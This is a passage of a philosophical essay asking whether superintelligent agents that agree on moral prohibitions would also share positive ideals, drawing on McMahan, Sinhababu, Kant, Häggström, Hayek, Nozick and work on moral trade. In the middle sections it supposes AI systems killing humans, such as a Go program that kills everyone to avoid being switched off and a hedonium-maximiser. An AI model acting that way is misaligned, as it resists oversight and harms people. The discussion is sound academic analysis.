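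Many people who see no loss when happy children are never born still think it would be wrong to create a child who would only suffer. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whom Roberts discusses, finds these two views hard to defend together. If a child's future misery counts against creating the child, future joy should apparently count in favour. The fact that a happy child who never exists has no interests doesn't explain the difference, because the same is true of a miserable child who never exists.

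Narveson argues that people can break a duty to prevent suffering only if somebody suffers. Creating a miserable child produces a victim, while failing to create a happy child doesn't. Benatar criticises Rivka Weinberg's similar argument for considering only what happens when people break the supposed duties to create happy children and to avoid creating miserable ones. If people fulfil these duties, the happy child exists and benefits, but the miserable child never exists to benefit from being spared. Those outcomes would support a duty to create happy children as much as the outcomes of breaking the duties count against it.

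Roberts tries to justify treating the miserable child and the happy child differently with her *loss distinction thesis*. She accepts that people who might exist matter for their own sakes, and even that they lose something by never existing. But she holds that a person's loss counts against a future only if the person exists in that future. The miserable child's loss therefore counts against the future in which the child exists, while the happy child's loss from never existing doesn't count. Roberts claims only that the thesis is credible, and that McMahan can't assume it is false without begging the question.

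McMahan's main example is a distant planet where most settlers would have good lives and a few would have terrible ones. Suppose 900 settlers would have lives worth +10 each and 100 would have lives worth −10 each. The total is +8,000, but counting only the misery gives −1,000, which is worse than the zero for an empty planet. If only the misery counted, we would have to leave the planet empty, which seems too strict.

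Roberts agrees that settling the planet is permissible, because each possible settler has a nine in ten chance of a good life, and we let parents take similar gambles for a child they already have. But she ranks the outcome in which some settlers are miserable below the empty planet. So an agent that ranked futures as she does and always chose the highest would leave the planet empty if it foresaw that even one settler would be miserable, although settling it was permitted.

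Roberts quotes a dilemma that McMahan faces about our reason to create happy people. If that reason is weak, our reason to prevent extinction may be weaker than many people believe. If it is strong, people will have a duty to have children much more often than most of us accept. One possible reply is that the reason is weak for each child but adds up across many. A couple's own plans could then easily outweigh their reason to have a child, while a trillion happy lives could still matter enormously.

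Roberts doubts that reasons to create happy lives grow stronger with the number of lives. She imagines holding a suffering kitten, and doesn't think that creating twenty happy kittens would make up for abandoning it. This seems right, but it may show only that those who already exist take priority. In the childless extinction case, creating happy lives wouldn't require abandoning anyone.

### Wanting humanity to continue

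Someone who rejects the total view can still have reason to regret the childless extinction. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how we would react if we learned that everyone would die thirty days after our own natural deaths, or that no more babies would ever be born. He thinks many of our activities would seem pointless. A researcher might give up on a cure for cancer that was decades away, and even reading and music might lose some of their appeal. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he adds that valuing things such as science or music normally includes wanting them to last.

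In the childless extinction case, the last people live well by stipulation, so they avoid the despair Scheffler describes. It may be hard to believe that such people could exist, and Roberts makes a similar point about Jonathan Glover's imaginary pill, which makes everyone as happy as possible but infertile. Scheffler's reasons also depend on what people are attached to. If the last people no longer minded whether music survived them, or if the superintelligence that looked after them had never cared, it is unclear whether these reasons would apply.

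Johann Frick's *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) offers a reason to preserve humanity that depends less on anyone's attachments. Frick argues that humanity is valuable as an end in itself, and that we have reason to preserve what is valuable in this way. He denies that extinction is wrong because it prevents happy lives, and Beard and Kaczmarek criticise him for this in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019). But his view shows that someone could agree with Narveson about having children and still think the last people let something valuable disappear.

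Frick's reason to preserve humanity might not require a large population, since a few thousand people could be enough to keep humanity going. The reason may also lapse once humanity is extinct. A machine switched on after the last person had died would have no humanity left to preserve, whereas the total view would still give it a reason to create new happy lives.

All these views can agree that the last people wronged nobody, but they disagree about whether a future can be worse for lacking something good when nobody exists to miss it.

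## The view that the reasons behind prohibitions also support ideals

If superintelligent agents all refused to cause gratuitous suffering, something must have led them to agree. They might have understood what is bad about pain, or questioned their own goals until only defensible ones remained. Either process could also lead them to agree on what is worth creating, so it would be surprising if they agreed only on prohibitions. We would then have less reason to fear a future in which agents obey every prohibition but create nothing good.

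### From pain to pleasure

A child who touches a hot stove learns that pain is bad without anyone telling her, and she seems to learn just as directly that pleasure is good when she eats a ripe peach.

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, bases an argument on this kind of learning. He calls it *phenomenal introspection*, which means attending to an experience to find out what it is like. He thinks that someone who attends to pleasure notices that it is good, just as someone who attends to a sound notices its volume. Since introspection is reliable about volume, he argues, we should trust it about pleasure too. Galileo reasoned similarly that because his telescope had been accurate about distant things on Earth, he had reason to believe it when it showed him moons around Jupiter. Sinhababu says his arguments support the badness of displeasure and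 the goodness of pleasure equally.

Sinhababu also argues that no other source of moral belief is reliable on its own. Societies have disagreed even about whether genocide is permissible, so the processes that formed their moral beliefs must have produced many false ones. Our moral feelings evolved because they helped us survive and reproduce, and it would be a coincidence if they also led us to true moral beliefs. He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing.

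The utilitarian philosophers de Lazari-Radek and Singer also think that the good consists in certain states of mind, not in satisfied desires. According to a review of their book *The Point of View of the Universe* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they reject objective list theories too and find it most plausible that only pleasure is good in itself for a being that can feel.

Superintelligences that reasoned like this would share a positive ideal and would regard the silent widget factories as a waste of a galaxy. But they might not share the sample list, because nobody can learn by introspection which actions are right. On Sinhababu's view, the belief that lying or painless killing is wrong in itself comes from the same unreliable processes that once led people to approve of genocide. An agent that trusted only introspection would have no independent reason to keep such a rule when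 breaking it would create more pleasure.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, discusses a passage in which Bostrom supposes that hedonistic utilitarianism is objectively true. A superintelligence that acted on it would turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains produce pleasure far less efficiently, so it would kill us all. Bostrom suggests that, if we could choose the machine's values, we might keep the Milky Way for ourselves and let it convert the rest of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies.

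### Whether pain and pleasure are really alike

Carlsmith rejects the idea that experience shows us the value of pleasure. Some philosophers think goodness is a property beyond pleasure and anything else in the natural world. They have to explain how anyone could detect it, and Carlsmith thinks being directly acquainted with a pleasant feeling doesn't help.

Sinhababu can avoid this objection because he thinks that goodness is pleasure, in the same way that water is H₂O. But a machine could accept this and still not care about pleasure. Both difficulties apply equally to pain, so anyone who doubts that experience can teach a machine to value pleasure should also doubt that it can teach the machine to avoid causing pain.

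The argument from pain to pleasure is in more trouble if the two differ in some important way. One suggestion is that suffering counts for much more. Andreas Mogensen, one of the philosophers behind the paralysis argument, discusses whether it does in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Suppose a unit of suffering counts a thousand times as much as a unit of pleasure. A civilisation with a million units of pleasure and 100 of suffering would then score

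1,000,000 − (1,000 × 100) = 900,000

which is still far better than nothing. With 2,000 units of suffering, the score would be −1,000,000, and an agent that thought this way would leave the planet empty. It would still have a positive ideal, but it would insist on pleasure with hardly any pain in it. The happiness machines would suit it better than a civilisation in which people fell in love and sometimes had their hearts broken.

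Introspection can't settle Benatar's claim that absent pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody, because nobody can attend to a pleasure that never happens. Introspection also can't show that the absence of pain is good, so Benatar and his opponents both need another argument.

Sinhababu has a second argument that might supply one. He defines a good event as one that should please every possible being with moral feelings, or that they should all hope for if it is uncertain. He thinks these feelings represent the world, as sights and sounds do, and so ought to be accurate. He argues that pleasure can be accurate for all these different beings only if it resembles what it represents, just as the word "buzz" fits a bee because it sounds like one. Since only pleasure resembles pleasure, he concludes that everyone should hope for pleasure. This seems to include the pleasure of people who might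 one day live in a galaxy that is now empty.

The argument relies on resemblance as a test of accuracy, which is doubtful, since a lecture about boredom isn't more accurate for being boring. The definition also covers only beings that could have pleasant or unpleasant feelings, so it excludes a machine that could feel nothing.

We might instead have different duties regarding pain and pleasure. Many people believe they are specially responsible for the pain they cause, but not for the pleasure they fail to give. For example, a dentist would do something terrible by drilling a healthy tooth for fun, but not by failing to amuse patients. Someone can therefore think that pleasure is as good as pain is bad, and still accept a strict rule against causing pain but no matching duty to create pleasure.

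Agents could share a prohibition without sharing a positive duty, but they might still share a preference. If an agent refuses to cause pain because it understands what is bad about it, and also understands that pleasure is good, it would be odd for the agent not to care whether a galaxy was full of happy people or empty. The argument from pain to pleasure is quite strong for such agents, but it doesn't apply to agents that avoid causing pain only because others might retaliate.

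### What two hedonists could still disagree about

Even if superintelligences all accepted hedonism, they might want different futures. Forethought describes two people who both come to accept classical utilitarianism. To want the same future, they would still have to agree on what pleasure is, and on which sizes and types of brains, or other physical structures, produce it most efficiently. If they agreed that the right computation is enough to produce a mind, they would also have to agree on which of the experiences computation could support are best. Some would be experiences nobody has ever had, and a person might not be able to have others without becoming a different person.

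Hedonists don't even define pleasure in the same way. Sinhababu defines it as whatever makes someone feel better, with everything else held fixed. In their book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer equate it with desirable states of consciousness, and they return to the question of how best to define it in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, a reply to their critics. A cold, exhausted climber just below the summit might be in a state she finds highly desirable even though it doesn't feel good. She might count as having great pleasure on the second definition but very little on the first.

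Such differences could matter enormously. Suppose one sincere hedonist thinks the best experience is a deep calm, and another thinks it is a rapid series of ecstasies. Each gives their own favourite 100 points per unit of energy and the other's 1 point. If the first fills a galaxy with calm, the second will think that 99% of the achievable value has been lost.

Forethought assumes here that there are no objective moral facts. In that case, nothing about the experiences determines which is best, and two people would be extremely unlikely to pick the same one from the vast number possible. More reflection might not help, because people also have to choose how to reflect. They can differ over how much to trust their first intuitions, how much to value a simple theory, and how far to move from their present views.

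Sinhababu would deny that the choice is so open. He thinks how good something feels is an objective fact, and that feelings lie on a single continuous scale. If he is right, the calm and the ecstasies each have a place on that scale, and a superintelligence might discover where. It would also need to know which physical structures feel anything, and nobody can yet tell that from a wiring diagram.

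Agents could face the same uncertainty about suffering, but it would do less harm to their agreement. If they disagreed about which machines could suffer, they could avoid mistreating any machine that one of them was worried about. Similarly, a cook whose guests disagree about which mushrooms are poisonous can leave out all the doubtful ones, but leaving things out won't help if they disagree about which meal would be the best of their lives. So even if agents learned about pain and pleasure in the same way, they could more easily act together on what they learned about pain.

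### Kant's idler

Immanuel Kant tried to derive both prohibitions and ideals from what a rational being can will, without relying on the value of pleasure. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he asks whether a person could act on a principle and also will that everyone act on it, as if by a law of nature. One of his examples is a man who wants to borrow money by promising to repay it, though he knows he never will. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and he could not borrow money by making one, so a world in which his principle was a universal law could not exist.

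Another of Kant's examples is a man with a useful talent who is comfortably off and would rather enjoy himself than develop it. Kant admits that a world where everyone lived this way could exist, but he says that the man cannot will such a world. As a rational being, the man necessarily wants his abilities to develop, because they are useful to him for all sorts of possible purposes.

Kant uses these examples to distinguish two types of duty. A *perfect duty*, such as the duty not to make lying promises, rules out particular acts, and people may not make exceptions just because they feel like it. An *imperfect duty* requires a person to adopt an aim but leaves her some freedom over how and how much to pursue it. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant names two aims that everyone must have, their own perfection and the happiness of others. A woman who is gifted at chemistry and the violin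 may give up the violin, and may do less chemistry while she looks after her sick father, but she may not decide that she has no reason to develop any of her talents.

If Kant is right, rational agents who agreed on prohibitions would agree on some ideals for closely related reasons. In the *Groundwork*, he considers a world in which people never interfere with one another's happiness but do nothing to promote it. He says that humanity could survive like this, but that people who treat one another as ends in themselves must also try to further one another's aims.

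Kant's argument about the idler could rule out some barren futures. If everyone freely chose to spend their lives idle, nobody would break a rule on the sample list, but everyone would neglect the imperfect duty to develop their talents. If people fulfilled that duty, the world would contain some skill and probably some knowledge.

It would do much less to change a paperclip maximiser. The maximiser would agree that abilities are useful for all sorts of purposes. Self-improvement is one of the goals that Häggström, following Bostrom, expects almost any sufficiently intelligent agent to adopt as a means. The maximiser would develop its talents to the full and use them to make paperclips. Kant could object that it should also further the aims of others, but this would make no difference if there were no others in the galaxy.

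Imperfect duties also don't require anyone to create new people. The last humans in the story of the happiness machines might have spent their lives pursuing both of Kant's required aims, developing their talents and helping one another, and then died childless. The machines they left behind never grow, but they aren't neglecting their talents if they have none.

### Restating ideals as prohibitions

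Someone might think the distinction between prohibitions and ideals is just a matter of wording. We can restate "create friendship" as "do not fail to create friendship", which sounds like a prohibition. On this view, agents who agreed on every prohibition would also agree on every ideal.

In *The Act Itself* (1995), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a useful test for distinguishing making something happen from allowing it. On his account, a person makes something happen if most of the alternatives open to them would have avoided it, and allows it if most would not have. Suppose a man pushes a parked car, and it rolls down a hill and crashes. He makes the crash happen, because almost any other movement he could have made would have left the car where it was. If the car is already rolling, and he could stop it only by kicking a rock under a wheel but doesn't, he allows the crash, because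 almost anything else he could do would also let it happen.

We can use the same idea to ask how many options a rule leaves open. "Do not push the car" leaves the man free to make nearly any movement, while "Do not fail to kick the rock" leaves him almost no choice. Both rules begin with "do not", but only the first leaves most options open, as an ordinary prohibition does.

The difference is much greater for an agent with a galaxy to arrange. Nearly all the possible arrangements of rock and gas contain no minds, and so no suffering or friendship. A rule against causing suffering therefore allows almost all of them, but a rule against failing to create friendship excludes almost all of them. Even if we call the second rule a prohibition, we can still ask whether agents would agree on prohibitions this demanding. The fact that nearly every human society forbids murder gives us little reason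 to think they would, because hardly any society forbids people from failing to create friendship where there is none.

Options can be hard to count. We could describe the man as having one way to kick the rock or a thousand slightly different ways. Bennett tries to solve this by comparing all the ways a person could move, but the results are sometimes strange. He imagines a man in a sealed room full of metallic dust. If the man keeps perfectly still, the dust will settle and complete an electric circuit. Any movement will prevent this. On Bennett's test, the man makes the circuit close by keeping still, which many people find hard to accept. Still, the test gives a sensible result for rules, since a rule against keeping still would leave the man free to do almost anything else.

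The test also shows that the distinction is one of degree. A ban on every causal contribution to harm, which could stop a woman from driving to buy milk, leaves so few options that it is as restrictive as many ideals. A duty to rescue drowning people restricts a person a great deal when somebody is drowning, but not at all otherwise. Bennett didn't think the difference between making and allowing matters morally in its own right. Someone can agree and still use his test to see how much of the future a rule would settle.

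### Whether reflection leads to ethics

An agent might also acquire ideals by thinking about its goals. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, begins with Bostrom's claim that programmers cannot write a complicated goal into a machine in full detail, so the machine will have to learn it. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" is too vague, because it leaves open whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if it is too small to hold paper or if there is no paper left to hold.

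It is puzzling how an agent could learn a final goal. If it corrects the goal by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along, but without such a standard the change seems arbitrary. Petersen replies that people do something in between. They look for *coherence*, a way of making their beliefs and desires fit together without treating any of them as beyond question. When Scrooge comes to prefer warmth and company to money in this way, we could say that he has a new goal, or that he has found out what his vague old goal of happiness involves.

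Petersen thinks a machine that looked for coherence could end up being ethical. It would want its future selves to share its goals. But because software can copy and divide itself, there would be no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. The machine would therefore see itself as part of a chain of agents that pass on their goals, with its human designers earlier in the chain. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would interpret that goal in light of its designers' goals and make paperclips people could use. The designers' goals are connected to those of other people, so the machine would eventually try to make everyone's goals fit together. Petersen suggests that this may simply be what ethical reasoning is.

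A machine that reasoned like this would acquire ideals as well as prohibitions, because humans want music and friendship as well as safety. It might have a reason to fill an empty galaxy with life, if its designers had hoped for that. But humans want incompatible things, and there could be many coherent ways to combine them. The machine could also understand where its goal came from without adopting the purpose behind it, just as a man who inherits a bakery may know that his grandmother founded it to feed the poor and still sell only wedding cakes.

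Petersen admits that coherence alone doesn't make an agent good, citing the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He also admits that his argument may fail for a machine whose goal is so simple that it has nothing to learn, such as making copies of one precisely described paperclip. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

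Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, rely on a broader ability to question goals. They think that people who worry about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two ways. These people mean a general intelligence like ours but greater when they argue that a machine could escape our control, but only skill at achieving whatever goal it has when they argue that it could have any goal. Müller and Cannon point out that a general intelligence can also consider why it is doing a task. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

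They imagine a vastly improved Go-playing program that works out that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why it could think these thoughts but not others, such as that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. The thought about stabbing supports a prohibition, while the one about winning ranks goals. If the program could reach both by the same kind of reflection, it is hard to see why it would stop at prohibitions.

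Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals and might sometimes do so. But he thinks it would rarely change them, for the reason Bostrom gives. A paperclip maximiser that considered preserving ecosystems instead would judge that option by how many paperclips it would produce.

Häggström describes one exception, in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser obeys, the stronger machine will maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser changes its goal only because this is the best way to get paperclips.

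Häggström gives a similar answer about the Go program. It can consider the claim that killing everyone would be bad even if this made no difference to its games. But if the program takes "bad" to mean "leads to fewer wins", it will conclude that the claim is false, just as a more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Müller and Cannon would presumably reply that "bad" doesn't mean "leads to fewer wins", and that such an intelligent machine would know this. But even if the program understood the claim as we do, it might still not care.

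The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence couldn't recognise a better goal and adopt it. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found something more worthwhile. Forethought describes a person with such an open-ended goal as wanting to promote the good *de dicto*, meaning that she wants to do whatever is best, even if that differs from what she now believes is best. Forethought doubts that most humans are like this. A man buying his wife a birthday present may suspect that after a million years of moral reflection he would spend the money on strangers, but he will probably still buy the present.

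Häggström concedes that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what they disagree about. He would be wrong if there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent would learn and act on, a combination he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

Even with this combination, Häggström notes, agents could end up with different goals, because the true morality might let them break ties however they liked. If the true morality consisted only of prohibitions, nearly every choice among permitted futures would be a tie. The Moral Realism Tall Order therefore guarantees agreement on ideals only if there are true ideals.

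### Whether the replies undermine prohibitions too

Dung makes much the same reply to Müller and Cannon as Häggström does. He acknowledges that intelligence and good moral judgment sometimes seem to go together, and cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. But a superintelligence, like his amoral professor of ethics, might not be motivated to follow its own good advice.

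Humans seem to change their final goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. This is hard to reconcile with hunger strikes, in which people refuse food for a cause. He also suggests that humans and AI systems may differ, and that training may fix the goals of many AI systems regardless of what they work out by reasoning.

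If these replies succeed, they apply to prohibitions as much as to ideals. A machine that isn't moved by the thought that friendship is worth creating may not be moved by the thought that killing is wrong either. So anyone who uses Dung's reply to argue that reflection would not lead agents to shared ideals cannot then rely on reflection to make them keep the sample list.

Agents could still keep the prohibitions for other reasons. They might want protection from one another, or they might expect powerful civilisations in general to show restraint. Dung's reply doesn't affect these reasons, because they serve goals the agents already have. But agents with these motives have little reason to share an ideal. A paperclip maximiser gains something by not attacking an equally powerful rival, but nothing by creating a happy person who would otherwise never exist. Developers could also train a system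 to refuse to kill, whatever it concluded about ethics. Its refusal wouldn't be evidence about its ideals unless they had trained those too.

Moral insight might also motivate agents, but too weakly to outweigh their other goals. The widget-maximiser could make 100 widgets with suffering workers, 95 with silent factories or 20 by founding a civilisation. Suppose it comes to see both that suffering is bad and that a flourishing civilisation is good, and will give up at most 10 widgets for each of these insights. It will switch to the silent factories, which make only 5 fewer widgets, but it won't found the civilisation, which would mean giving up another 75. An observer might conclude that it had learned a prohibition and no ideal, when it had learned both and acted only on the one that required the smaller sacrifice. If the silent factories made only 50 widgets, it would use the suffering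 workers instead.

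## The view that prohibitions are enough when people supply their own ends

Neighbours usually get along even though they seldom agree on what makes life worth living. A retired judge can breed orchids while the couple next door save for a pilgrimage, as long as nobody robs them or destroys their property. Liberals, in the philosophical rather than the American party-political sense, think a whole civilisation could work this way. The essay *The technology of liberalism* describes their aim as giving everyone a sphere that others may not violate, then accepting whatever happens within those limits.

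If liberals are right, agreed prohibitions can safely leave final goals open, because people already have plenty of ends of their own and the rules only have to stop them from ruining one another's.

### Hayek on rules for strangers

Hayek (1982), in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, explains why such rules are mostly prohibitions. The members of a small band know one another and share purposes, so their rules can require joint action, such as driving the deer towards the river. Rules that must also cover strangers with other purposes cannot prescribe aims, but they can give each person a protected domain and forbid everyone else to interfere with it. Hayek accepts that such rules "only limit the range of permitted kinds of action" and regards this as their great merit.

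He allows a few exceptions. Children have duties to their parents, English common law requires help for people in danger on the high seas, and some countries require people to save a life when they can. He expects such duties to stay rare because it is hard to write a general rule that specifies who must act. If ten people on a beach see a swimmer in trouble, lawmakers would have to decide which of them should go in.

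The rules also can't forbid everything that hurts someone. A woman who stops buying bread from the village baker may ruin him, and if she cuts down a tree in her own garden, her neighbour may grieve for it. Hayek thinks the rules should protect only the expectations they define as legitimate. This could help liberals avoid the paralysis of forbidding every contribution to harm, since a woman who drives out for milk may contribute to harm without entering anyone's protected domain.

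Hayek's rules include more than the sample list. He thinks every large society of strangers has needed what David Hume called the three fundamental laws of nature: stable possession, transfer by consent and the keeping of promises. He suggests that societies that began very differently may arrive at property and contract independently, much as unrelated species evolve similar features. This gives a reason to expect agreement on prohibitions without assuming that anyone feels pain, so it might apply to machines that trade with one another.

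His view of justice as an adaptation to ignorance seems less suited to superintelligences. He says a society of omniscient people would have no place for justice, because they would judge every action by its known effects. But the ignorance he describes includes the lack of a common ranking of different people's ends. More intelligence would not supply that ranking to agents that simply want different things, so they might still need rules that define each agent's domain.

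Hayek doesn't promise good results. He thinks one person may gain a great deal from a just transaction while another loses everything in an equally just one, and that the outcome is neither just nor unjust if nobody intended it. By that standard, everyone's lawful choices could leave a galaxy empty without any injustice. A liberal who hopes for more than justice needs a reason to think free people would use their domains well.

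### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick worried that a minimal state, which does little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud, might seem "pale and unexciting". In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he tries to show that it is inspiring. He lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the Buddha, and doubts that one kind of life would be best for them all.

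Bader's *The framework for utopia* explains the model behind Nozick's argument. Suppose a man could create any world, with its inhabitants, by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power and may leave for worlds they imagine themselves. If he makes himself emperor, his subjects will probably imagine the same world without him and move there. A world is *stable* if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world where they would rather live. A stable world is therefore the best world by its own inhabitants' standards, and because people's standards differ, there will be many such worlds.

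In real life, communities take the place of imagined worlds. A monastery, a commune and a city of gamblers could exist side by side under one minimal state. Unless people can leave a community, their staying is not good evidence that it suits them. A woman may remain in a village she dislikes because moving would cost too much or because somebody has barred the road. The minimal state removes only the second obstacle. Essential Scholars adds that people can abandon communities that turn out badly, because membership is voluntary.

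Nozick contrasts a *design device*, in which somebody works out the ideal society and builds it, with a *filter device*, in which people try many social arrangements and drop those that fail. He prefers the filter because nobody knows enough to design utopia. Filtering is a serious answer to the worry that agents will never agree on an ideal. The two hedonists who disagreed about calm and ecstasy could each found a community, and people could try both.

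However, the filter keeps whatever the members want to keep. Bader points out that Nozick's model judges only institutions, so a world could count as utopian and still be miserable in other respects. The model also relies on the inhabitants' own standards, so Nozick does not have to say what is good. If they want widgets, for example, the stable community will be a widget factory. A world with no inhabitants is also trivially stable, because nobody in it can imagine a better world.

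Nozick has to forbid people from specifying the preferences of those they imagine. Otherwise the would-be emperor could make his world stable by imagining subjects who adored him. But people who can build minds could actually do this. The happiness machines would never leave their factories, which would show only that their makers had designed them to be content. A liberal could forbid anyone to design minds that way, but parents and teachers also shape preferences, and it is hard to say which shaping is wrong without some view about what is worth wanting.

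Nozick also hoped the framework could be common ground for all utopians, whatever they wanted. He admitted it would not satisfy those who want to force everyone into a single pattern. Bader concludes that this argument and Nozick's others for the minimal state as a framework for utopia do not establish what Nozick intended.

### What common-sense utopia contains

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a common-sense utopia that is roughly the future a liberal hopes the framework will produce. It contains much more than an absence of wrongdoing.

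| What it contains | What agreed prohibitions contribute | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to do almost anything harmless | Nearly all of it | Enough wealth to use the freedom |
| Bargaining in place of war | Most of it | Something each side wants from the other |
| A hundred billion people | Nobody kills them | Somebody who wants to have children |
| Wonderful happiness | Nobody makes them miserable | People who want happiness and know how to find it |
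| Many cultures to choose from | Protection from conquest | People with different tastes |
| Scientific progress | Very little | Curiosity, or a use for the results |
| Earth as a natural paradise | At most, an end to the damage | People who love nature enough to restore it |
| Little suffering among animals and digital minds | Protection from cruelty | Somebody who cares about suffering that nobody caused |

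Suppose we replaced the hundred billion people with a hundred billion unconscious widget-maximisers that kept every rule. They would still be free and at peace. But they would stop doing science once no further discovery could help them make widgets, and they would have no reason to replant a forest. Wild animals might even continue to suffer, since a lion that eats a gazelle alive is not an agent that could break an agreement.

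A liberal can reply that humans supply their own ends. No law requires people to eat lunch, because they get hungry. People also want children, friends and gardens without being told to, and with enough money and time they would probably pursue these things more. This reply is reasonable for humans, but it depends on traits that humans have, and agreement on prohibitions doesn't guarantee that those who own the future will share those traits.

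Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe ways free and wealthy humans could go wrong. People might own digital minds as they now own software, and a broadly liberal society might ban the most valuable goods because they seemed unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs. A liberal could condemn both mistakes on liberal grounds, at least if digital minds count as persons.

### How moral trade works

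When people with different ideals own different things, they can often all do better by trading. Forethought gives the example of a multi-millionaire who longs to own every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he may be able to buy most of the coins, because most of their owners would rather have his money.

In *moral trade*, people exchange things to make the world better as they see it. A woman who cares about recycling might stop dropping litter if her neighbour, who hates litter, starts to recycle, and both would then think the street had improved.

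Forethought applies the idea to the whole accessible universe. Suppose most people would be content with a common-sense utopia, while a small group of total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other galaxy. If there are about a hundred billion galaxies, as Bostrom supposes, the utilitarians would lose about one part in a hundred billion of what they wanted.

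The majority might agree to trade with the utilitarians even if it owned nearly everything. Suppose it started with 99% of the galaxies, including most of the Milky Way, and the utilitarians started with 1%. The majority has little use for the distant galaxies, so it might exchange them for the utilitarians' share of the Milky Way and some help in running it. The utilitarians would then get almost all of what they wanted instead of 1%.

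Sometimes two groups can share a galaxy. Hedonists want bliss and some objective list theorists want wisdom, so they might fill a galaxy with people who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group values that galaxy 80% as much as one devoted entirely to its own ideal. If they share every galaxy this way, each group gets 80% of the value it would get from having them all to itself, while dividing the galaxies equally would give each only 50%.

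Superintelligent advisers could find such bargains and write contracts that nobody could break. Even a few people who cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay everyone else to treat them well, if good treatment cost little. Forethought thinks this kind of trade, combined with partial agreement about what is good, is more likely to lead to most of the achievable value than everyone coming to agree. If this is right, it may be enough for some superintelligences to have a good positive ideal and own something that the others want, even if the others don't share that ideal.

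### When trade fails

Trade achieves much less when both sides value all resources without limit. Suppose the hedonist who favours calm and the one who favours ecstasy each own half the galaxies, and each thinks the other's favourite experience is worth 1% of their own. A hundredth galaxy is worth as much to them as the first. Neither can offer the other anything better than a galaxy, so they keep what they have and each gets

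0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 1% = 50.5%

of the value they could imagine. A hedonist who began with a thousandth of the galaxies would get only about 1.1%. Similar ideals can even make trade harder. Two people who worship different gods may want the same temples, while either could strike a good bargain with an environmentalist who wants forests.

The outcome then depends on how much those with good ideals own at the start. Forethought guesses that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists will make up about one in a hundred of the people whose desires grow in proportion to their resources. Today, hardly anyone except altruists has desires on a cosmic scale. But this may change when people are rich enough to satisfy their ordinary wants and have superintelligences to help them think of new ones.

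Concentrated power is a further problem, because a small group of owners is less likely to include anyone with the right ideals. If one agent owns everything, nobody else has anything to trade. A rule against theft doesn't prevent this, because it only protects galaxies that somebody already owns. People also need a rule about who may claim unowned galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that if the first to arrive could keep what they found, nearly everything might go to whoever was quickest and most willing to grab it. Equal shares would spread power more widely, but with little scope for trade, many galaxies might belong to people with no use for them. A majority could also prevent the best futures by banning what a minority valued most, even in galaxies it would never visit.

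Threats could do the most damage. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat billions of them unless an animal lover handed over her resources. Whether or not she gives in, she will probably think the world worse than if the threatener had never existed. If people who hold the right moral view are less willing than others to make threats, they could lose most of what they own to extortion, even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

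Suppose that people use 99 galaxies well, for a value of +1 each, and use one to carry out a threat, for a value of −1. The total is 98. If bad things count a hundred times as much as good ones, the total becomes

99 − 100 = −1

and the future is worse than nothing. Forethought admits that it has not studied threats in much depth. Few people write about them publicly, partly for fear of encouraging them.

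Agreed prohibitions would greatly help the liberal with the problem of threats. An agent that will not cause gratuitous suffering can't credibly threaten to torture animals, unless it thinks its goal is important enough to justify the torture. It could still threaten to bulldoze a beautiful, uninhabited planet, but people would have less reason to give in if suffering is what they most want to avoid. So if people agreed on the sample list and were motivated to follow it, that might remove one of the main obstacles to a good future through trade, though it wouldn't determine what anyone should create.

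### What respect for boundaries secures

The liberal still assumes that some of the agents with resources want something worthwhile. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith tests liberal principles on people who don't seem to. ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser.) He separates the fear that such an agent will kill people and take their property from the fear that it will gain enough power to fill the future with worthless things. Liberal norms forbid the killing and stealing, but it is much less clear what they imply about the worthless things if no one is killed or robbed.

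Carlsmith imagines a growing sect that arose in the 1960s. Its members are kind and meticulously law-abiding, and they mainly want to spend their own money making paperclips, which they store in their gardens, garages and warehouses. Their neighbours collect stamps or get drunk in front of bad television. A liberal would leave the sect alone as long as it doesn't hurt anyone. Someone who objects to what other people do with things that are properly theirs has what Carlsmith calls *meddling preferences*.

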